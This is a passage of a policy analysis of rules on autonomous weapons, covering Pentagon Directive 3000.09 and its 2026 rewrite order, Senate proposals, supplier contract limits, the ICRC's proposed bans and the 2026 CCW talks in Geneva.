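Since the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, it probably would not have required a senior review of Maven before the strike on the school in Minab.

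The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon that attacks anything matching a stored profile is autonomous. *Just Security*'s "The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul" describes a case the definition leaves unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered for cover.

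Assuming a tank can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, each one could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The drones can search this area for tanks, but they may be unable to tell whether a tank they find belonged to the formation the commander selected. The drones are therefore now selecting the individual tanks themselves.

The directive's treatment of homing missiles suggests how to resolve this. A missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous only if its users follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. A search of 314 square kilometres could hardly meet that standard, so the swarm should count as autonomous once the formation has broken up.

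### Why "judgment" and not "control"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons must be designed to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the more common phrase "meaningful human control".

The government defends its wording by arguing that a person can control a weapon without exercising judgment. An operator who must press a button before every shot has complete control, but may press it by reflex whenever the software recommends a target. A commander who has studied an area, chosen the hour and limited the search may exercise far more judgment in using a munition that nobody can steer. The Congressional Research Service explains that judgment, under the policy, means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

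The officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations are a good example of control with little judgment. Their case shows that control is not enough, but it does not show that judgment is enough. A commander who judges well at launch may learn ten minutes later that a bus has stopped beside the target, and deciding then to abort the strike makes no difference if nobody can call the munition off.

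In places, the directive requires human control without using the word "control". Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or get more input from an operator. Their displays must show operators what the system is doing and which actions it will take by itself. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready did not know which actions that system would take by itself. The rule on time and area is close to a limit, but the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander can comply with the rule while intending a nine-hour search over farmland or a five-minute search at sea.

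### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls it "a flexible term" and says that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is reasonable up to a point, since a ship's gun and a drone over a town should not have the same rule.

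Critics reply that the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is so flexible that it gives reviewers no clear reason to reject a weapon. The Arms Control Association found the 2023 version remarkably similar to the first and noted that it again left the phrase unexplained. Amoroso and Tamburrini's bridge rules, which set a level of human control for each combination of mission, surroundings and weapon, show that the Pentagon could have been more specific while keeping the standard flexible.

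The vagueness also makes the policy easy to misdescribe. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop for critical decisions, and it sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that select and attack targets without one. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop" for such decisions and that the directive maintains this. The official may be describing current practice correctly, but that practice can change without an amendment to the directive.

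### Two approvals

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps each attack within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for realistic tests, adequate training, a completed legal review and a system for detecting changes in the surroundings or the data.

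The officials must review a weapon again if a change to its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures takes it outside what they approved. For example, a missile approved to search for armoured vehicles in a war between tank divisions would probably need a new review before an air force used it to search for targets among insurgents in pickup trucks.

The review does not guarantee that a weapon makes few mistakes. The directive requires services to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Under this definition, services do not have to achieve the lowest possible risk by never attacking. No useful weapon could meet a standard of zero risk, so some definition like this is necessary. But it leaves the officials who review the weapon to decide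 how much weight to give the risk of a mistaken attack.

### Exemptions and people as targets

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode do not need the senior review. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they select only equipment ("materiel") as targets and defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels on operations, and another covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

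The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that defended staffed bases and crewed vehicles, provided they did not select people as targets. The 2023 version instead limited the targets to "materiel", which has much the same effect. It also extended the exemption to weapons located away from the base they defend and to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles.

The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is the more questionable change. Automatic fire is easiest to justify when it saves the people under attack. In the earlier calculation for the Patriot, the probability threshold for firing fell as the number of people the incoming missile would kill rose. With nobody aboard the vessel under attack, that number is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent, so firing can never save lives on average. Losing the vessel might endanger people elsewhere, but this depends on what it is protecting,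 which should be established before its guns are exempted from review.

Neither version of the directive bans weapons that select people, but such weapons don't qualify for the exemption for defence and have to pass the senior review. Limiting the exemption to materiel targets protects people less than it seems to, because a crewed aircraft is also materiel. The two aircraft that Patriot missiles shot down in 2003 would probably both have counted as materiel targets.

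A Pentagon official quoted by DoD ManTech, a defence manufacturing programme, called the 2023 update "a clarification, not a major change". The update was meant partly to correct a misreading by some leaders in the department, who, according to Lawfare, had treated the 2012 version as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. The definition of an autonomous weapon changed only slightly. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, refers to a "human operator", and the 2023 text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person.

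### What officials can waive

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Critics call this a second weakness because one official can set aside a check that normally requires three officials. The directive does not define urgent need or say how long a waiver lasts.

The waiver covers only the two approvals and the list of things the officials must verify. Designers must still allow for human judgment, the services must test the weapon realistically, and lawyers must review it. But by waiving the approvals, the Pentagon loses an outside check on whether the service that wants the weapon has met those requirements.

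According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, to report every year until 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved or deployed, and to notify Congress of any waiver. These duties would make it harder to waive the directive in secret, but they don't give Congress the power to block a waiver.

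### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of artificial intelligence in defence and intelligence. It ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, though it could have issued one without an announcement. In a late October article, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026), an outside expert still describes "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the department's term. It is therefore too early to say what the update changes.

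In the paragraph of the memorandum that orders the update, the White House asks for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not mention human judgment. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Taken literally, that would exclude any AI-guided munition that searches for targets out of radio contact, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The White House probably did not intend this, given how much of the memorandum is about removing barriers. But if the Pentagon adopted the definition for weapons, its rule would be stricter than the current one.

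Yearly reviews could make the directive stronger or weaker. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date after six months, which is a good reason to revisit the definitions often. But a limit that the Pentagon reconsiders every year is easier to relax when it becomes inconvenient.

The update could also address particular risks. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, according to Gallego's office. Just Security has called for it to explain how the classes apply to groups of connected weapons and to AI that plans attacks, since autonomy may no longer be located in a single weapon. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, is less worried about the revision because he expects the military to insist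 on reliable weapons. He would rather Congress put the human role into law.

### The Senate's proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes it, the draft would turn the senior review into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also say what a weapon needs in order to meet that standard:

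- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system
- a way to intervene in an attack or end it
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

This list comes close to requiring control as well as judgment. Without exceptions, it would seem to rule out L5, because nobody can supervise a munition that has lost its radio link. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The outcome may depend on details such as whether a timer that switches the munition off counts as a way to end an attack. NOTUS points out that the bill does not say what human judgment would look like in practice.

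The records would help investigators, who may otherwise be unable to find out why a drone operating without a communications link hit a particular vehicle. The draft would also collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Before the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army had only anecdotal reports of near misses from the 1991 war, and a systematic record might have made the danger harder to dismiss.

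One provision would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, whatever the military advantage. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

The proposal has two practical weaknesses. It relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. And the House committee's version is much less specific. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave most of the decisions to the Pentagon.

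The final bill was still unsettled in early October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The proposal's prospects may improve in the next Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill the committee based its text on, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027.

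### Limits written by a supplier

The Pentagon buys much of its software from companies, which can write their own limits into contracts. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March.

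The government makes its case most clearly in NSPM-11, which Trump signed a few months later and which names no company. The White House wants contracts to ensure that no supplier can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or significantly change it without the government's approval. The military reason is that a commander cannot base plans on a tool that its maker may switch off during a war. There is also a democratic reason, since the memorandum bases public trust in the military on a chain of accountability from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission, and a private company has no place in that chain.

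The case for the supplier's limit is that the government's own rules exclude little. Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 bans fully autonomous weapons as such, so "any lawful use" includes them. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive or waive the senior review. A contract clause would have added a fixed limit to the directive's flexible standard. The company that trained a model may also know better than its users how it fails.

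Such a clause would still be a weak way to protect civilians. The Pentagon can buy from a competitor that does not insist on it, and a supplier may never learn how the military uses a model on secret networks. The clause would also need to define "fully autonomous" precisely. Under the directive, a gun that fires automatically while its crew supervises is an autonomous weapon, but many people would not call it fully autonomous. If the parties did not specify whether their agreement excluded L4 or only L5, it could break down the first time the Pentagon wanted to use the model in missile defence.

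NSPM-11 made the government's position a general policy. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A supplier that wants to bar the use of its products in autonomous weapons now risks losing its government contracts, so limits on these weapons depend more on the directive and Congress.

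### How the Pentagon carries out its rules

Weapons that use AI must also follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI, and the senior review checks that they do. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had fallen behind on the plan. Military Times reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April. The division in charge of the plan had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and a council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

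The GAO also asked about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the results:

| Answer | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 |
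| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The risks identified by six teams are not necessarily a bad sign, because a team that looks for risks usually finds some. It is more worrying that three officials did not know about monitoring. Monitoring is how the Pentagon would notice that a system approved for one environment was operating in another, and the directive requires it before troops receive an autonomous weapon. But ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules.

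The empty posts directly affect human judgment. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that to exercise judgment over a military AI system, people need a robust understanding of where it works and where it fails, which comes from testing and training. An operator without that understanding can have a formal veto but no good basis for using it, as the Patriot crews did. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing problem and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

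In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command should begin operating by October 2027, and its mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and in large numbers.

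Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the weapon is used. Suppose officials approve a weapon that they expect to make one unintended attack in every 1,000 uses. If the military uses it 500 times a year, it should expect one such attack every two years. At 50,000 uses a year, it should expect about one a week. The directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, but not when the military decides to use a hundred times as many of them. The update could close this gap by having officials approve a maximum expected number of unintended attacks per year and requiring a new review before wider use would exceed it.

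## The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomy in weapons, and other governments can change their own rules too. Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to adopt a binding treaty instead, which would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others.

### Two bans

The first ban would cover weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. Attackers must direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and the ICRC argues that they cannot do this if they cannot predict what the weapon will strike. Its main examples are weapons that keep learning after activation and some swarms, whose drones can react to one another in ways nobody planned. The ban would also cover a normally predictable weapon in circumstances that make it unpredictable. For example, a user who knows how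 a radar seeker behaves in clear weather may be unable to predict what it will do when the enemy is broadcasting false signals.

The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. A soldier's legal status can change within seconds, and states have not agreed on a single way to surrender. Some regard a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, see it as an offer to talk. The ICRC doubts that a stored target profile could cover every such signal. It adds that a large swarm unable to recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, which could violate the rule against denying quarter (fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared).

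The word "directly" narrows this ban considerably, because an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with its crew inside. A tank remains a military objective whatever its crew is doing, so the argument about changing status is weaker here. But if it is wrong for a machine to decide that a soldier dies, it is hard to see why that becomes acceptable when the soldier is in a tank. The ICRC is following the precedent of the 1997 treaty, which banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. Armies will find such a ban easier to accept, but it does not fully answer the dignity objection.

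### Restrictions on the rest

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons only under restrictions, each of which addresses a difficulty for the person who activates the weapon.

| Restriction | Reason |
|---|---|
| Attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | A lorry or hotel is a lawful target only while an army is using it, and a sensor cannot reliably tell when that use ends |
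| Limit the time and area | The longer and wider the search, the likelier it is that conditions have changed since activation |
| Limit the number of attacks | The user must judge every possible strike in advance, and each extra strike makes that harder |
| Operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Civilian harm depends on who is nearby at a moment the user cannot know, and damage to a city's infrastructure can hurt people far away |
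| Let a person supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off | Attackers must cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful |

Only the last restriction depends on military circumstances. Armies would have to provide supervision "to the maximum extent feasible", and where it is not feasible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or disable itself. The other restrictions are fixed limits, but the ICRC gives no figures for time, area or number of attacks. Governments would have to negotiate those, and military needs would certainly influence the result.

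A ship's gun firing at missiles on the open sea would comply with the ICRC's proposal. The Harpy NG could hunt radars over an empty desert for a limited time, but not over farmland with a village in it. The quadcopters reportedly sent to destroy everything they encountered near Chasiv Yar would fall under the ban on targeting people. The proposal does not cover drones that follow a lorry their pilot has marked, or software such as Lavender, because the ICRC does not class them as autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is stricter, since it requires a person to choose each target unless states have agreed to an exception.

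The Red Cross's proposed rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present goes too far if states apply it literally. Iron Dome protects towns, so it is most useful where civilians live. States could reasonably exempt defences against rockets, which have nobody aboard.

The ICRC's paper on the law, first published in October 2025 and later updated, keeps the 2021 demands and explains how each follows from existing rules of war. It also argues that most armies already act in line with the demands, since they mainly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under supervision. The paper urges states to act before practice changes. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995 before armies had fielded them, and compliance was good. By contrast, some military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel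 mines before their rivals do.

This history is encouraging, but states may have found blinding lasers easy to give up because they did not expect to need them much. Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, are testing autonomous drones because jamming defeats the alternatives. The argument from current practice has also weakened since October 2025, after the Zaporizhzhia attack and Fedorov's account of Ukrainian drones in autonomous mode killing soldiers.

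### From guiding principles to a draft text

The talks in Geneva have moved towards rules in small steps. In 2018, according to AP's *Group*, experts from dozens of countries agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". One was that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles that states affirmed in 2019, which are not binding, also cover the application of the law of war and legal reviews of new weapons.

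In 2023, the parties to the CCW gave a group of government experts the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). That wording let supporters of a treaty and supporters of voluntary guidelines work on the same document. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it repeatedly over the next three years.

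The 18 December 2025 version of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. States could not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, and could keep only the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures. All other autonomous weapons would be lawful if armies followed the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions when using them, and maintained "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

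This structure is similar to the ICRC's, but the main ban is much narrower because it largely repeats existing law. It leaves states to argue about whether a weapon that targets people can ever comply. An earlier draft, from November 2024, went further by prohibiting the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* complained that the text no longer made clear that a lack of such control warranted a ban. It also objected to the loss of a requirement, close to the ICRC's first ban, that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable".

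### The disputed words

Several disputes over wording affected which weapons the rules would cover. The *CCW Report*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes one over the word "identify". The chair put the word back into the definition, so that it covered weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Some delegations feared that this would narrow the definition. If a weapon has to perform all three functions, a state could claim that its munition is exempt because an analyst had already identified the targets it was sent to find. The chair added a paragraph to address this.

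The campaign group Article 36 (2025) found a similar problem in the phrase "an integrated combination" in an earlier definition. A state might read it as covering only weapons with all their functions in one physical unit. A drone that receives its targets from a computer on the ground, with no person involved, could then fall outside the rules.

The longest argument was about the human role. A United Nations transcript of an earlier session records that Britain had suggested "human involvement" instead of control and judgement. This would have been a much weaker standard, because even an officer who approved a list of names without reading it would meet it.

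The order of the words also changed in the final round. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred "human judgment and control" but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Without that clarification, "human" would apply only to judgment, and a government could argue that software was providing the control.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to his summary in the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements require control and human judgment, and people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Some of what Human Rights Watch had found missing therefore seems to have been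 restored. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and at this one they had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. The United States, which had suggested a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

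Russia also contested the procedure, blocking the agenda on the first day, 16 November, by demanding that observers such as the ICRC speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which cites the German news agency DPA. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that some formal meetings were cancelled because of further Russian objections.

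The conference was due to end on 20 November, but delegates reached a compromise only at about 4:30 the next morning, according to WUWM's *Killer robots*, an NPR report. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. A group of experts will write it and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were complying with the CCW's existing rules.

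Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have for the first time agreed to write an instrument, but the states that oppose binding rules have promised nothing about its legal force.

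The size of the majority depends on what is being counted.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Moving towards negotiations on the basis of the experts' draft |
| August 2026 | More than 70, of which 66 were CCW parties | The same |
| October 2026 | 163 | A resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument |
| November 2026 | About 100 | Binding rules within a fairly short time |

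The August figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026), and the figure of about 100 comes from Reuters, cited in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The 66 parties were just over half of the CCW's 128. The resolution attracted more support than binding rules, probably because a government can vote to negotiate "an instrument" without accepting that it must be a treaty.

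### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and said autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm the law is meant to prevent. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

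There is a good case for part of this position. The law of war applies to weapons that nobody had imagined when states wrote it, and a commander who sends an unpredictable munition into a crowded town already violates it. If software can tell a radar from a school more reliably than a frightened soldier can, banning the software could lead to more civilian deaths. Treaties are also slow to change, so definitions written in 2028 might fit the weapons of 2035 poorly. Voluntary guidelines would be easier to update, and states that would never sign a treaty might accept them.

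The ICRC's paper partly supports this side, since a treaty might seem redundant if nearly all the proposed restrictions already follow from existing law. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires, and that agreed rules would give commanders and designers the same guidance everywhere. Russia's own statement supports this reply, because if each state may choose its own form of human control, "existing law" will permit a nine-hour search in one army and forbid it in another.

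The claim that autonomy reduces harm also assumes that armies will use it for that purpose. A more accurate weapon does not protect civilians if an army chooses the wrong targets. Russia offered no evidence for the claim in its statement. Two months earlier, a drone it had apparently sent towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had killed three people.

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object to machines deciding to kill even if the machines were perfectly accurate. An ICRC legal adviser told WUWM that leaving such decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology" and called it a moral red line, a phrase the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has also used.

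This dignity objection, that a human should decide whether a person dies, is strongest against weapons that target people, so the two sides are furthest apart over those weapons. It is not a reason to prefer a ten-minute search to an hour-long one, so limits on time and area have to be justified by the argument about civilian harm. The two sides could perhaps agree on weapons that attack radars or missiles, because tests and combat records can show how long and where such weapons are safe to use.

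### What the public accepts

Public opinion has some bearing on the moral argument because the Martens clause, which the ICRC cites, refers to "the dictates of public conscience". *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 with 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of artificial intelligence, from 1 to 7.

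| | Software supports decisions | Software makes suggestions during operations | Software acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying targets for future air strikes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

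In every country, people gave the non-lethal uses higher average ratings than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the software did more, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Removing the person reduced support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones.

Even so, the average rating for that system was below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (In one place, the paper instead gives the midpoint as 3.5.) The public seems uneasy about autonomous killing, but the averages do not suggest that most people think it should never be allowed.

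The best predictor of support was how good people thought AI was for society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. A belief that machines should never decide who dies predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, but made almost no difference to overall support for military AI. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they did not want their country to lack a powerful technology.

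The survey uses only one example for each combination of lethality and autonomy, so people may have reacted to other details. For example, safe evacuation routes sound humane whoever recommends them. The fully autonomous example is a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. The question also does not specify whether the "enemy units" are vehicles or soldiers on foot, a distinction on which the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people depends. The survey did not cover Russia, Israel or Ukraine.

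### What consensus does to the balance

CCW parties decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a decision. If each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 128). In reality, states do not decide independently, and a few military powers are much more likely to object than the rest. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, any deal is likely to reflect "the lowest common denominator".

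The need for consensus favours military considerations over humanitarian ones. All 128 states must agree to new restrictions, so any one of them can block them. While the parties disagree, armies remain free to develop autonomous weapons under their own reading of existing law.

Consensus also has advantages. It produced the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. If the United States, Russia and China all accept a definition of human control, it may influence more weapons than a stricter one they ignore. All three accepted the September text, despite its compromises. But armies had not fielded blinding lasers when they were banned, whereas the major powers are already investing heavily in autonomy.

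### A treaty outside the Convention

Governments frustrated with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty outside it, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) recommends the UN General Assembly as a more inclusive forum for addressing autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed and 15 countries abstaining.

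Without a veto, supporters could adopt both of the ICRC's bans and agree on figures for time and area. Their treaty might also affect states that don't join. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying anti-personnel mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU. The ICRC credits the landmine treaty with a vast decrease in mine victims.

The main drawback would be that the states most likely to use autonomous weapons could refuse to join. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). If Ukraine joined a treaty that Russia rejected, it would have to give up weapons that Russia could keep using, which would put Ukrainian soldiers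 at greater risk.

Outside pressure may also work less well than it did for mines, because companies and officials would find it easier to deny that their weapons were the prohibited kind.

Supporters of a treaty don't have to choose a forum yet. They can use the two years in Geneva to settle the figures the ICRC leaves open and test them against weapons armies already own. If one party blocks the result in 2028, the others would have a nearly finished treaty to take elsewhere.
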